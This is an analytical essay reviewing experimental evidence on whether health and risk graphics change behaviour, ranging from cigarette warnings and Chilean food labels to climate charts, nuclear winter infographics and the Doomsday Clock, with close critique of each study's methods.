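Telling people that a virus is more dangerous could make them more careful or make them give up. *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested this with 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a high expert estimate of how infectious COVID-19 was, a low one, or neither. The more infectious participants believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance, which the researchers call a fatalism effect.

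It can be a reasonable response. Imagine a shop worker who has 40 risky contacts in a month and can avoid half of them. If each contact carries an independent chance *p* of infection, the worker's risk for the month is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ with all 40 contacts and 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ with 20.

| Chance of infection per contact | Risk with 40 contacts | Risk with 20 contacts | Benefit of avoiding half |
|---|---|---|---|
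| 1% | 33% | 18% | 15 percentage points |
| 5% | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
| 20% | almost 100% | 99% | 1 point |

As a virus becomes more infectious, avoiding contacts at first becomes more worthwhile. Beyond a certain point, the remaining contacts are enough to infect the worker anyway, so avoiding the others hardly helps. Someone who greatly overestimates infectiousness may think they are in the last row when they are in the first. An accurate, lower estimate could then make them more careful. The calculation leaves out protecting other people, which could still be a good reason to stay at home.

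Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the researchers used the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of believing that the virus is more infectious. This works only if the expert estimates changed people's willingness solely through that belief. If an estimate also made people trust the authorities more, for example, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of that trust to beliefs about infectiousness. They also measured only what people said they would do. Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, registered the trial on 27 April, a month after it ended, so the registration could not limit how the researchers chose to analyse the data.

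Fatalism explains why people who saw the Guttula charts doubted that masks work, but not why they felt less threatened, since a fatalistic viewer should feel very threatened.

### Does a frightening message need a remedy?

Psychologists have studied this question for decades using fear appeals, messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they ignore the advice. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) pooled earlier studies and concluded that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when people also got a strong message about what they could do. When that message was weak, strong fear appeals produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject.

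*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by d = 0.29. They worked better when they included a statement that people could carry out the recommended action or that it would help. But the researchers found no support for the claim that fear appeals backfire without such a statement.

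*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had used stricter criteria and reached a less favourable conclusion. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy in every combination, and only six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and a stronger efficacy message changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

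These reviews disagree partly because they compared different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared studies whose messages included an efficacy statement with studies whose messages didn't, and the two groups of studies may also differ in topic, audience or quality. Peters, Ruiter and Kok avoided this problem by using experiments that each varied efficacy. Their evidence better shows what changes behaviour, but six studies can easily miss a modest effect of threat when efficacy is low. Neither review shows that frightening messages without a remedy usually do harm, but the evidence that such messages change behaviour is weak.

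The average effect may also overstate how well fear appeals promote social distancing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions they have to repeat. People had to choose to distance every day for months.

The fatalism experiment does not necessarily contradict the finding that fear appeals rarely backfire. A typical fear appeal is meant to make the harm seem worse without making the remedy seem less effective. Telling people that a virus is more infectious can both make the harm seem more likely and make the remedy seem less effective. Telling them that the illness is more severe would not make the remedy seem less effective, because avoiding a contact prevents the same number of infections whether the illness is mild or severe.

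A fear appeal without an efficacy statement may also reach people who already know the remedy. Smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung already know that quitting would help. In the early weeks of a new epidemic, many people do not know how to protect themselves, so leaving out the remedy could do more harm than the average of past studies suggests.

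## When has a graphic changed what people actually do?

The best randomised evidence that a graphic can change behaviour comes from cigarette packets. In a four-week American trial, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings on their packets said they had tried to quit, compared with 34% of smokers with text warnings. The evidence for other graphics is weaker. After black warning labels appeared on food in Chile, people bought much less sugar than expected from earlier trends, but the same law also restricted advertising. In trials that relied mostly on self-reports, people who saw scans of their own bodies changed some habits slightly.

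### People who meant to stay at home

Most experiments on epidemic graphics measure only what people say they plan to do, so how useful they are to a health agency depends on the gap between intention and behaviour. Falco and Zaccagni (2021), in *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*, measured this gap in a randomised trial in Denmark from 25 March to 7 April 2020, when the law did not require anyone to stay home. They tested written messages, not charts. Statistics Denmark invited 29,756 residents to a survey. Those who accepted saw either no message or a message on a red background asking them to stay home as much as possible. They then said how long they planned to spend outside the next day, and a second survey asked how long they had actually spent outside.

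Some messages named a consequence of going out, such as an overloaded health care system, which puts the flatten-the-curve chart's argument about hospital capacity into words. Without a message, 9.5% of people planned to stay at home all day and 14.6% reported doing so. The table shows how many percentage points each message added.

| Consequence named in the message | Planned to stay at home | Reported staying at home |
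|---|---|---|
| Harm to the reader | +4.4 | +2.9 |
| Harm to the reader's family | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Harm to other people | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Overloaded health care system | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| None, only the advice | +2.5 | +3.2 |

Only the messages about the reader and the family reliably changed plans, and no message reliably changed reported behaviour. The figures do not quite support Falco and Zaccagni's conclusion that people largely failed to follow through on their intentions, because each estimate for behaviour has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. The message about harm to the reader may have had no effect on behaviour, or as large an effect as it had on plans. The trial needed about 2,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point rise, but it had around 1,000 in each group whose message named a consequence and 500 in the group without a message.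 The plain advice and the hospital message had slightly larger estimated effects on behaviour than the others, contrary to the paper's statement that the messages with weaker effects on plans had even weaker effects on actions.

The message about harm to the reader changed plans by an estimated d = 0.24 and behaviour by an estimated d = 0.12. The positive text that Muis and colleagues tested also changed reported precautions about half as much as willingness to take them. A reasonable first guess is therefore that the effect on behaviour will be half the effect on intentions, though two imprecise studies are weak evidence for a general rule.

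People's behaviour also differed from their plans in both directions. Of the people who planned to stay at home, 42% went out. If that share applies to people who saw no message, only about 5 or 6 in every 100 of them stayed in as planned, and another 9 stayed in without having planned to. People can end up staying in because of rain or a cancelled appointment, or going out because they have run out of food.

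The main measure was strict because it counted anyone who left their property at all as going out. Someone who cut their time outside from five hours to one would have followed the advice to stay home "as much as possible", but the trial would have recorded no change. Falco and Zaccagni suggest that many policymakers would consider a gain of less than 3 percentage points unimportant even if it were certain. That is debatable for a message that costs almost nothing, since Denmark has nearly four million people in the age group they studied, and 3% of them is more than 100,000.

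### Warnings on cigarette packets

Researchers have tested pictorial cigarette warnings for longer than any epidemic chart, but those tests also mostly measured reactions and plans. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people, but only one experiment, with 56 participants, measured smoking. In 2012 an American court blocked the government's pictorial warnings, saying the Food and Drug Administration had "not provided a shred of evidence" that they reduce smoking.

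Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) sought that evidence in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*. They recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought about eight days' worth of cigarettes to each weekly visit. Staff labelled the packets while the smokers filled in a survey. One randomly chosen group got pictures of diseases with new warning texts on the top half of the front and back, and the other got the existing text warnings on the side. A pack-a-day smoker could see the label around 600 times in a month.

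By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. Putting pictures on packets led to one extra attempt to quit for about every 17 smokers, and one extra person who had stopped for a week for about every 53. Intentions to quit rose by about d = 0.15 and the difference in attempts is equivalent to d = 0.14, so reported behaviour changed about as much as intentions did here.

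The pictures did not make smoking seem more dangerous. Both groups gave the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, for how likely smoking was to harm them. But the picture group felt more fear and disgust, thought more about the warnings and talked more about quitting. *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2018) found that the pictures changed almost no beliefs or attitudes, according to the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*. This suggests that a graphic need not raise perceived risk to change behaviour. Most smokers know that smoking is harmful, and the picture may work by reminding them as they reach for a cigarette.

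There are two serious objections to the trial. The picture labels were also larger, easier to see and differently worded, so a large text warning on the front might have had some of the same effect. And the smokers reported their own quit attempts, knowing that the study was about labels. If 3 in every 100 smokers in the picture group claimed an attempt they had not made, half the effect would disappear. Taking part may also have encouraged smokers in both groups to try to quit. In the month before the trial, 26% of them had made an attempt, and during it even in the text group 34% reported one, although being asked more often may explain some of this rise.

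Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, addressed some of these problems. They manufactured real packets in the drab olive that Australia requires. One group of smokers got packets with Australian pictures of gangrene, a sick newborn and throat cancer, a second got the same olive packets without pictures, and a third kept its usual brands. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the pictures from that of removing the branding. The researchers also measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in participants' saliva.

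| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,149 smokers | 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit |
| Duration | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Thoughts of quitting or plans to quit | More with pictures | More with pictures |
| Stopped smoking, pictures against usual packets | 5.7% and 3.8% (for 7 days) | 5.5% and 4.7% (for 30 days) |
| Change in cigarettes a day | Not reported | −2.2 and −2.0 |
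| Check on self-reports | None | Saliva tests, for two-thirds of participants |

Smokers who saw the pictures enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought about quitting more often. But they did not smoke less, as saliva tests confirmed, which is an example of the intention–behaviour gap in an addictive habit.

The trial was far too small to confirm or refute the earlier one. With just over 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect an effect on quitting only if the pictures roughly tripled the quit rate. It had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference in abstinence that Brewer and colleagues found. Its data on consumption were more informative, and make a reduction of more than about two cigarettes a day unlikely. The smokers also bought about half of their cigarettes in ordinary packets from shops, which let them avoid the pictures. A national law would prevent that. Participants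 in all three groups answered text messages about smoking and health for months, which may have made them think about quitting.

A more recent experiment measured behaviour directly, in 45-minute sessions. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 young adults smoke a waterpipe once with pictorial warnings on it and once without. They recorded how people puffed and how much carbon monoxide they breathed out afterwards, and report that the warnings reduced both smoking behaviour and exposure to toxins. Breath tests don't depend on people reporting their smoking honestly, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would smoke less often at home after seeing the same picture many times. Brewer and colleagues cite studies of national warnings in which some of the effects wore off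 over time.

### Black stop signs on Chilean food

Since 2016, Chile has required packaged food and drink to carry a black octagon for each limit it exceeds on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. A packet can carry up to four (*Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, 2025). Shoppers see the labels whenever they choose between products at the supermarket.

Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed the purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. The law covered the whole country, so they had no comparison group. Instead, they extended the trend from the three years before the law and compared it with what households bought. The table gives the differences for the law's second phase, from July 2018, when the limits became stricter.

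| | In products over the limits | In all purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | −37% | −20% |
| Sodium | −22% | −14% |
| Saturated fat | −16% | −10% |
| Calories | −23% | −8% |

The second column of figures matters more for health, because people replaced some of the calories they gave up. Purchases of products over the limits fell by about 52 calories per person per day, while purchases of other products rose by 15. These figures come from measured purchases rather than survey answers, and they cover three years under the law. No other study of a graphic discussed here has such good data on behaviour over such a long period.

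But the law that required the labels also banned the sale of these products in schools and limited advertising to children, and in 2018 it removed their advertisements from daytime television. Taillie and colleagues cite a study that found a 63% fall in television advertisements for such products in the second phase. The effect of the labels can't be separated from the effects of these other measures using the purchase data.

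Manufacturers also changed their recipes. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020) studied this response after the law's first phase in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*. Suppose a family buys a litre of the same soft drink every day, and the maker cuts its sugar from 10 grams per 100 millilitres to 4. The family's sugar from this drink falls from 100 grams a day to 40, and its sugar from drinks over the limit falls to zero, although nobody in the family has noticed a label or changed a habit. Drinks accounted for nearly all of the fall in sugar. They are easier to reformulate than food because sweeteners can replace sugar without spoiling the texture.

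If manufacturers used less sugar to avoid a black octagon, the graphic still changed what people consumed, because companies feared how shoppers would react. Reformulation is a rival explanation only for the claim that shoppers themselves responded. Calories from food over two or more limits fell by 20%, while calories from food over only one limit rose by 12%, which suggests that the octagons mattered. The advertising and school bans applied equally to products with one octagon and products with three, so they do not obviously explain this difference. However, biscuits and chocolate often exceed several limits, and the advertising ban may have affected them most.

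The estimated size of the effect also depends on which earlier trend the researchers extend. When they used only the last 18 months before the law, the fall in calories from food shrank or reversed and was no longer statistically reliable. The fall for drinks shrank but remained. The evidence that Chileans bought less sugar in drinks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they bought fewer calories in food.

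### Pictures of one's own body

A doctor can show a smoker an ultrasound scan of the fatty deposits in his own arteries, which is harder to dismiss than a picture of a stranger's lung. *Visualising health risks with medical imaging for changing recipients’ health behaviours* (Hollands, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 randomised trials, with 9,248 participants in total, that showed people images of their own bodies. The trials used scans of hearts and arteries, ultraviolet photographs of skin damage and close-up photographs of teeth, among other images, and many followed people for a year.

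| Behaviour | People | Effect of seeing the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 4,308 | 11% more likely |
| Brushing and flossing | 321 | d = 0.35 |
| Healthier diet | 467 | d = 0.30 |
| Physical activity | 1,877 | d = 0.11 |
| Protection from the sun | 487 | d = 0.14, not statistically reliable |
| Taking heart medication | 4,539 | d = 0.04, not statistically reliable |

The effect on smoking is small. If 10 in 100 smokers would have quit anyway, 11 would quit after seeing the pictures, and the data are also compatible with almost no effect. The effects on tooth care and diet are larger, but they are based on a few hundred people's reports of their own habits.

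Hollands and colleagues had concerns about bias in every trial. In some, the comparison group saw no picture and also got less attention. In a Danish trial, for example, only the people who saw their scans had an extra consultation with a nurse. Only one of the smoking trials confirmed abstinence with a biological test, and it found no benefit from the pictures. However, systolic blood pressure fell by about 1.6 millimetres of mercury across trials with 6,123 people. People cannot misreport their blood pressure as they can their diet, so there was probably a real change, though a small one.

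Most of this evidence is about pictures that people saw once, but VIPVIZA, a Swedish trial with 3,532 participants, sent its pictures again after six months. All participants had an ultrasound scan of their neck arteries, but only a randomly chosen group received a picture of the result, with an explanation and advice. After a year, that group's estimated risk of heart disease was about one point lower on a standard score than the other group's, according to *Impact of Image Interpretation of Carotid Ultrasound Findings on Lipid Management* (2025). *AI-Assisted Carotid Ultrasound for Nonexpert Use in Primary Care Cardiovascular Prevention* (2026) reports that people who saw the pictures had slower thickening of the artery walls over three years, and that more of them started taking cholesterol-lowering drugs.

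These are physical changes over years, and no study of an epidemic chart has shown anything close to that. But Wennstig, Själander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations* that the trial was open-label, so people knew whether they had received a picture. Some of the benefit may also have come from doctors treating these patients more actively, since cholesterol-lowering drugs usually need a prescription. A longer follow-up, *Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial* (2026), reports benefits six years after the start. If "delayed intervention" means that the comparison group eventually received pictures too, the later results compare seeing them early with seeing them late.

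Personal relevance alone does not explain the successes. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?*, a review of earlier reviews, found little evidence that telling people their own risk has strong or consistent effects on behaviour. Pictures were the most promising format and numbers did poorly, but even pictures produced more null results than positive ones. Few of the programmes reviewed tried to strengthen people's belief that they could change or that changing would help.

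### Repetition, timing and control

The cigarette warnings and the Chilean labels have three things in common: people see them repeatedly, see them at the moment of choice, and can act on them alone. A smoker can put the cigarette back, and a shopper can take the other yoghurt, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. These features plausibly explain why the graphics worked, but the explanation comes from looking back at a few successes, and some of the other cases fit it better than others.

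| Graphic or message | Repeated | At the moment of choice | About the viewer's own act | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette warnings (Brewer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | More attempts to quit |
| Cigarette warnings (Strong and colleagues) | Yes, on about half of cigarettes | Yes | Yes | None detected |
| Chilean food labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer purchases, with several possible causes |
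| Scans and photographs of the viewer's body | Usually not | No | Yes | Small, for some habits |
| Danish messages | No | No, the day before | Yes | None detected |
| Flatten-the-curve chart | Yes, for many people | Rarely | Only partly | Unknown |

The scans suggest that repetition and timing aren't necessary, since a patient usually saw the picture once, in a clinic, and any change took place at home over the following months. The trial by Strong and colleagues suggests that the three conditions together aren't enough. Smokers in that trial handled the pictures for three months and still smoked about as much as the others, although the trial was too small to show whether the pictures affected quitting.

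People's motivation before they saw the graphic may matter as much. Over a quarter of the smokers in the trial by Brewer and colleagues had tried to quit in the month before it began, while Strong and colleagues chose smokers who were not ready to quit. A picture may mainly help people who already want to change. The Danish results neither clearly support nor contradict this idea. People in poor health, who had most reason to stay at home, seemed to respond more strongly to a warning about infecting their families. But only 603 respondents were in poor health, spread over ten groups, so this could easily be chance.

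None of these trials isolated the effect of when and how often people see a graphic. To do that, researchers would have to show everyone the same picture and vary only its timing and frequency. They could put a warning on some smokers' packets and post the same warning to other smokers once a week. If the warnings on packets worked no better than the posted ones, timing would not be the reason they work.

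The flatten-the-curve chart clearly met only the condition of repetition. Many people saw it daily in the spring of 2020, but mostly in the news or on social media rather than at the door of a crowded bar. Its link to the viewer's own act was also weak, because one person who stays at home barely moves the curve. Much of the benefit of a lower peak also goes to strangers who need a hospital bed, whereas a smoker who quits gets most of the benefit himself. The New Zealand version by Wiles and Morris made the link stronger by showing what one person could do. A poster of that version at the entrance to a supermarket or station would have met all three conditions better than the chart on a phone did. A health agency could have tested the poster by putting it up at some entrances and not others, then counting how many people went in or measuring how far apart they stood.

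## Do graphics move opinion on global threats that no one person can avert?

Graphics can make a global threat seem more serious, but there is little evidence that they change which policies people support, and nobody seems to have shown that they lead people to act. Unlike a smoker who sees a warning on a packet, someone who sees a chart about climate change or nuclear war can do little alone except vote, campaign or persuade others, so the most important outcome is political opinion. Researchers have run large randomised experiments on climate messages, but few tested a picture. For nuclear war, the best evidence is one survey experiment in which infographics slightly lowered support for a nuclear strike.

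### Making slow change look sudden

Winters may warm by only a degree or two over a lifetime, while one winter can easily be several degrees colder than the next. On a graph of yearly temperatures, the trend is therefore partly hidden by the scatter. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether people take the same trend more seriously when the graph shows a yes-or-no event. (The published version is *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).)

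Researchers told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. They randomly assigned each person to see a graph of either the town's average winter temperature or whether the lake froze, for each year from 1939 to 2019. They generated the graphs in pairs so that temperature and freezing were equally strongly correlated with time. Participants rated three kinds of change from 1 to 10.

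| Question | Saw temperatures | Saw the freezing record |
|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The difference in the first row is about d = 0.4, twice the typical effect of redesigning a COVID-19 graphic. Surprisingly, the second row shows that people who had never seen the temperatures thought the temperatures had changed more than people who had seen them did. The scale has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. It also had no group without a graph, so it can only compare the two designs.

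Liu and colleagues think the freezing record creates an illusion of sudden change. Suppose the chance that the lake freezes falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 80 years. The graph shows each year as a dot, at the top for "froze" or at the bottom for "did not freeze". Nearly all the early dots are at the top and nearly all the late ones at the bottom, so the lake seems to have stopped freezing around the middle, although the chance fell by the same one percentage point every year.

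In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw a freezing record said it contained a point of marked change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. They also built a statistical model that estimates when a change occurred. For each year *i*, it calculates how well the data fit one average before that year and a different average after it:

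P(change at *i* | data) ∝ P(data up to *i* | first average) × P(data after *i* | second average)

For a lake, the "average" is the share of years in which it freezes. The model's estimate of when the change happened was concentrated on a few years for the freezing records but spread over many for the temperatures, because ordinary variation could explain a run of warm winters. This suggests that the illusion comes from the data and not only from human carelessness. However, the model compares possible dates for a change without allowing for no change, so it explains why people agreed on the date better than why they saw a break at all.

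The illusion also seems to account for only a small part of the effect. People who saw a break rated the impact of climate change 0.7 to 1 point higher than people who didn't, and the freezing record made people 17 percentage points more likely to see one. Multiplying these suggests the illusion explains roughly 0.15 points, about a fifth of the 0.8-point difference between the two groups in that experiment. Even among people who saw a break, those shown the freezing record gave higher ratings (7.95 against 7.21). The illusion's true share could be larger, because a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how sudden a change looks, but other explanations are possible. People may care more about a lost skating season than about a warmer average. Liu and colleagues tested this by relabelling "did not freeze" as "above 29°F". The emotional wording made some difference when the trend was weak,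 but little when it was clear.

The result held in several replications, including one with five real lakes, where the difference was about d = 0.5. In that test, the researchers chose the lakes with the strongest trends in freezing and did not match the temperature graphs to them, so a clearer trend may explain some of the difference. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, thinks the work helps explain the appeal of "Show Your Stripes", a graphic that shows each year's temperature as a coloured stripe (NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy*). This is a guess, because the stripes come in many shades and the experiments did not include them.

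A British Psychological Society digest suggests that such charts could shock people into action, but the experiments took about two minutes and included no questions about policies, plans or behaviour. Although every dot on the freezing record is accurate, the sudden break is not. Someone who believes the climate changed abruptly in 1980 might be more alarmed, or might conclude that the damage is done.

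### Does a changed belief carry over to policy?

Another well-known climate graphic is a pie chart filled almost entirely with one colour, for the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change. The idea is that people who learn how strongly scientists agree will come to agree themselves, then worry, then support action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured each of these outcomes in an experiment with 10,527 people. It gave the 97% figure in a sentence instead of a pie chart, and the control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day.

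| Outcome, compared with the control group | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many climate scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Belief that society should do more about it | 0.02 |

The effect is smaller for outcomes less closely related to what the sentence says. Even the first row may exaggerate how much people learned, because they had read the number a few minutes before being asked for it. The estimate in the last row is precise enough to rule out an effect much above d = 0.08. Also telling people that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis did not increase worry or support for action.

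Before reading anything, participants estimated the consensus at 85% on average, only 12 points too low, so the message could correct them only a little. More than two-thirds had a university degree. The message corrected estimates somewhat more among right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they started further from the right answer. This is evidence against the worry that such messages backfire with sceptics. But an audience that knew less might also have changed its views on policy more, and some American experiments have found such an effect.

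The experiment included no picture, so it can't show whether a pie chart works better than a sentence. But it suggests that a better picture would not raise support for policy much. If a pie chart changed people's estimates of the consensus twice as much as the sentence did, and support for action rose in the same proportion, the effect on support would be d = 0.04. An experiment would need about 10,000 people per group to detect that reliably.

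In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) looked for more effective messages by asking experts for promising ideas and testing 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation, another tried to make climate change feel closer, and a third aimed to provoke negative emotions. The control group read a passage of literature. The trial compared psychological strategies and did not isolate the effect of any graphic, so it mainly indicates how much a single short message can achieve.

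The best strategy for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100, support for climate policies by 2.6 points, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media by about 12%. With around 5,000 people in each group, these estimates are quite precise. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which limited how far it could rise.

The trial also measured effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers funded the planting of one tree per page. None of the 11 strategies increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, including the letter and the attempt to make climate change feel closer. The strategies that reduced it were also the longest, so people may have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five others seemed to help, including a consensus message. But they did not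 randomly assign how long people took, and people who read slowly and carefully may also be more willing to check numbers. The eight-page limit also restricted how much any strategy could increase effort. The team planted 333,333 trees, or about 5.6 per participant, so many people must have been close to the maximum.

Provoking negative emotions increased sharing the most, but it also reduced tree planting and lowered support for climate policy among people who were sceptical or unsure about climate change. A campaign that chose its messages by how often people shared them would have picked this approach, despite losing support from some of the people whose votes it needed.

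Checking numbers for a charity is also a poor measure of political action, since a person can plant no trees and still vote for a carbon tax. Vlasceanu and colleagues point to research in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopted a climate policy. If that holds, the 2.6-point rise in policy support matters more than the failure to increase tree planting. Personal relevance doesn't guarantee action either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison of strategies, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, while some other strategies did better.

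### Infographics about nuclear winter

A nuclear war could kill many more people through famine than through blast and radiation. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested whether knowing about these effects makes people less willing to use nuclear weapons.

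A survey in January 2023, eleven months into the war in Ukraine, covered 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Half of them looked at two infographics for a minute. One explained how nuclear winter would happen, and the other showed how many people might starve after nuclear wars of three sizes, with up to five billion deaths after the largest. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia detonated three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and rated their support for several responses.

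| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without infographics | With infographics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| United Kingdom | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | −3.3 points |

Ingram describes the results as statistically significant at the 95% level. In a standard two-sided test on these counts, neither country's result is significant at that level alone (P = 0.08 for the United States and P = 0.15 for the United Kingdom), but the combined result is (P = 0.02). The plausible range for the combined difference is from almost zero to a fall of 6 points, and the estimate is equivalent to about d = 0.12.

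The report's summary gives more emphasis to a fall of one third among people who voted for the governing parties. The number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30, from 96 to 66. The drop in the whole American sample was 27, so support among all other Americans did not fall. The infographics may have worked mainly on Democrats, or chance may have made the effect look large in one group and absent in the other. Separate figures for Republicans and Labour voters would help to decide between these explanations, but the report does not give them.

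The groups differed in more than the infographics. People who saw them had also answered questions about nuclear winter and estimated how many people would die from explosions, radiation and starvation. Thinking about those deaths, or reading the same figures in text, could have changed their minds without any picture. People can also guess which answer the researcher hopes for after spending a minute on a graphic about mass starvation. But everyone, including the people without infographics, read a warning that a nuclear strike risked a wider nuclear war. This was the main argument against retaliation, so the warning may have made the effect smaller.

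Experiments without infographics support the same conclusion. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises two American survey experiments from 2018, in which vivid information about the effects of an attack reduced support for using nuclear weapons, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. The group campaigns against war and has an interest in the result, but its summary suggests that information about consequences can affect opinion without a picture.

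The science behind the infographics is also disputed. The figure of five billion comes from one study of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Ingram notes that researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 2018 that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter. He told participants that the scale was controversial, but a picture with a number in the billions may leave a stronger impression than the caveat. The invented attack also involved only three fairly small weapons, so the infographics were relevant only if readers believed that retaliation could lead to a war hundreds or thousands of times larger.

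### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known graphic about global catastrophe is the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close to midnight the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges humanity to be. No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing it changes anyone's beliefs, political views or behaviour. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the Clock gets articles written about it but has never produced public outcry or radical change. His judgement is informed but untested, and a graphic could have a useful effect much smaller than radical change.

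It is hard to say what the Clock should make people believe, because it has no scale that converts minutes into a probability. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the first setting because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025 and moved to 85 in 2026, the closest ever according to Green Matters. A reader can tell that the Bulletin thinks things have got worse, but not whether the danger has risen by a twentieth or doubled. Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk suggests treating the Clock as a measure of how leaders are responding to global risks, not of when a catastrophe might happen, though the picture of a clock close to midnight encourages the second reading. The Clock also shows a threat without a remedy, and there is only weak evidence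 that fear appeals of this kind work.

Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* reports a study that compared the Clock's settings with measures of health over time. The two are correlated, but both have been getting worse, and many other trends would match them just as well. The correlation doesn't show that the Clock affects anyone's health, and the researchers were mainly interested in the state of the world that the Clock is meant to represent.

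A better test would be fairly cheap. The Bulletin usually announces a new setting in January, so a polling company could ask the same questions in the week before and the week after. Any sudden change would show the effect of the announcement and its news coverage, if nothing else alarming happened that week. To isolate the effect of the picture, researchers could randomly assign people to read the same article with or without the Clock and ask which policies they support.

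### What a few points of opinion are worth

The experiments used different scales and comparison groups, so the table is only a rough guide. None followed participants beyond the first session.

| What people saw | Beliefs about the threat | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing record, compared with temperatures | d = 0.4 for perceived impact | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sentence on scientific consensus, compared with an unrelated one | d = 0.05 to 0.10 | d = 0.02 | Not measured |
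| Best of 11 climate strategies, compared with a literary passage | +2.3 points out of 100 | +2.6 points out of 100 | More willing to share, no more trees |
| Nuclear winter infographics and questions, compared with neither | Not measured | 3.3 percentage points fewer for a strike (d = 0.12) | Not measured |

If individual answers in the 63-country trial had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is common on such scales, the gain of 2.6 points in policy support is about d = 0.1. The nuclear infographics had a similar effect, while the consensus sentence had almost none. This may be because the infographics described a consequence of the policy that people were judging. Someone who learns that scientists agree about climate change can accept that there is a problem but still oppose a carbon tax, because they doubt that it would reduce the problem or that other countries would do their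 share. The three experiments differ too much in method to establish this explanation, but researchers could test it by showing some people a graphic of the threat and others a graphic of what a policy would do about it.

A change of 3 percentage points could decide a close referendum, but it matters less when opinion is lopsided, as it was on nuclear retaliation, which about four in five people did not support even without the infographics. In a real crisis, a few leaders would decide within hours whether to retaliate, and the poll did not include them.

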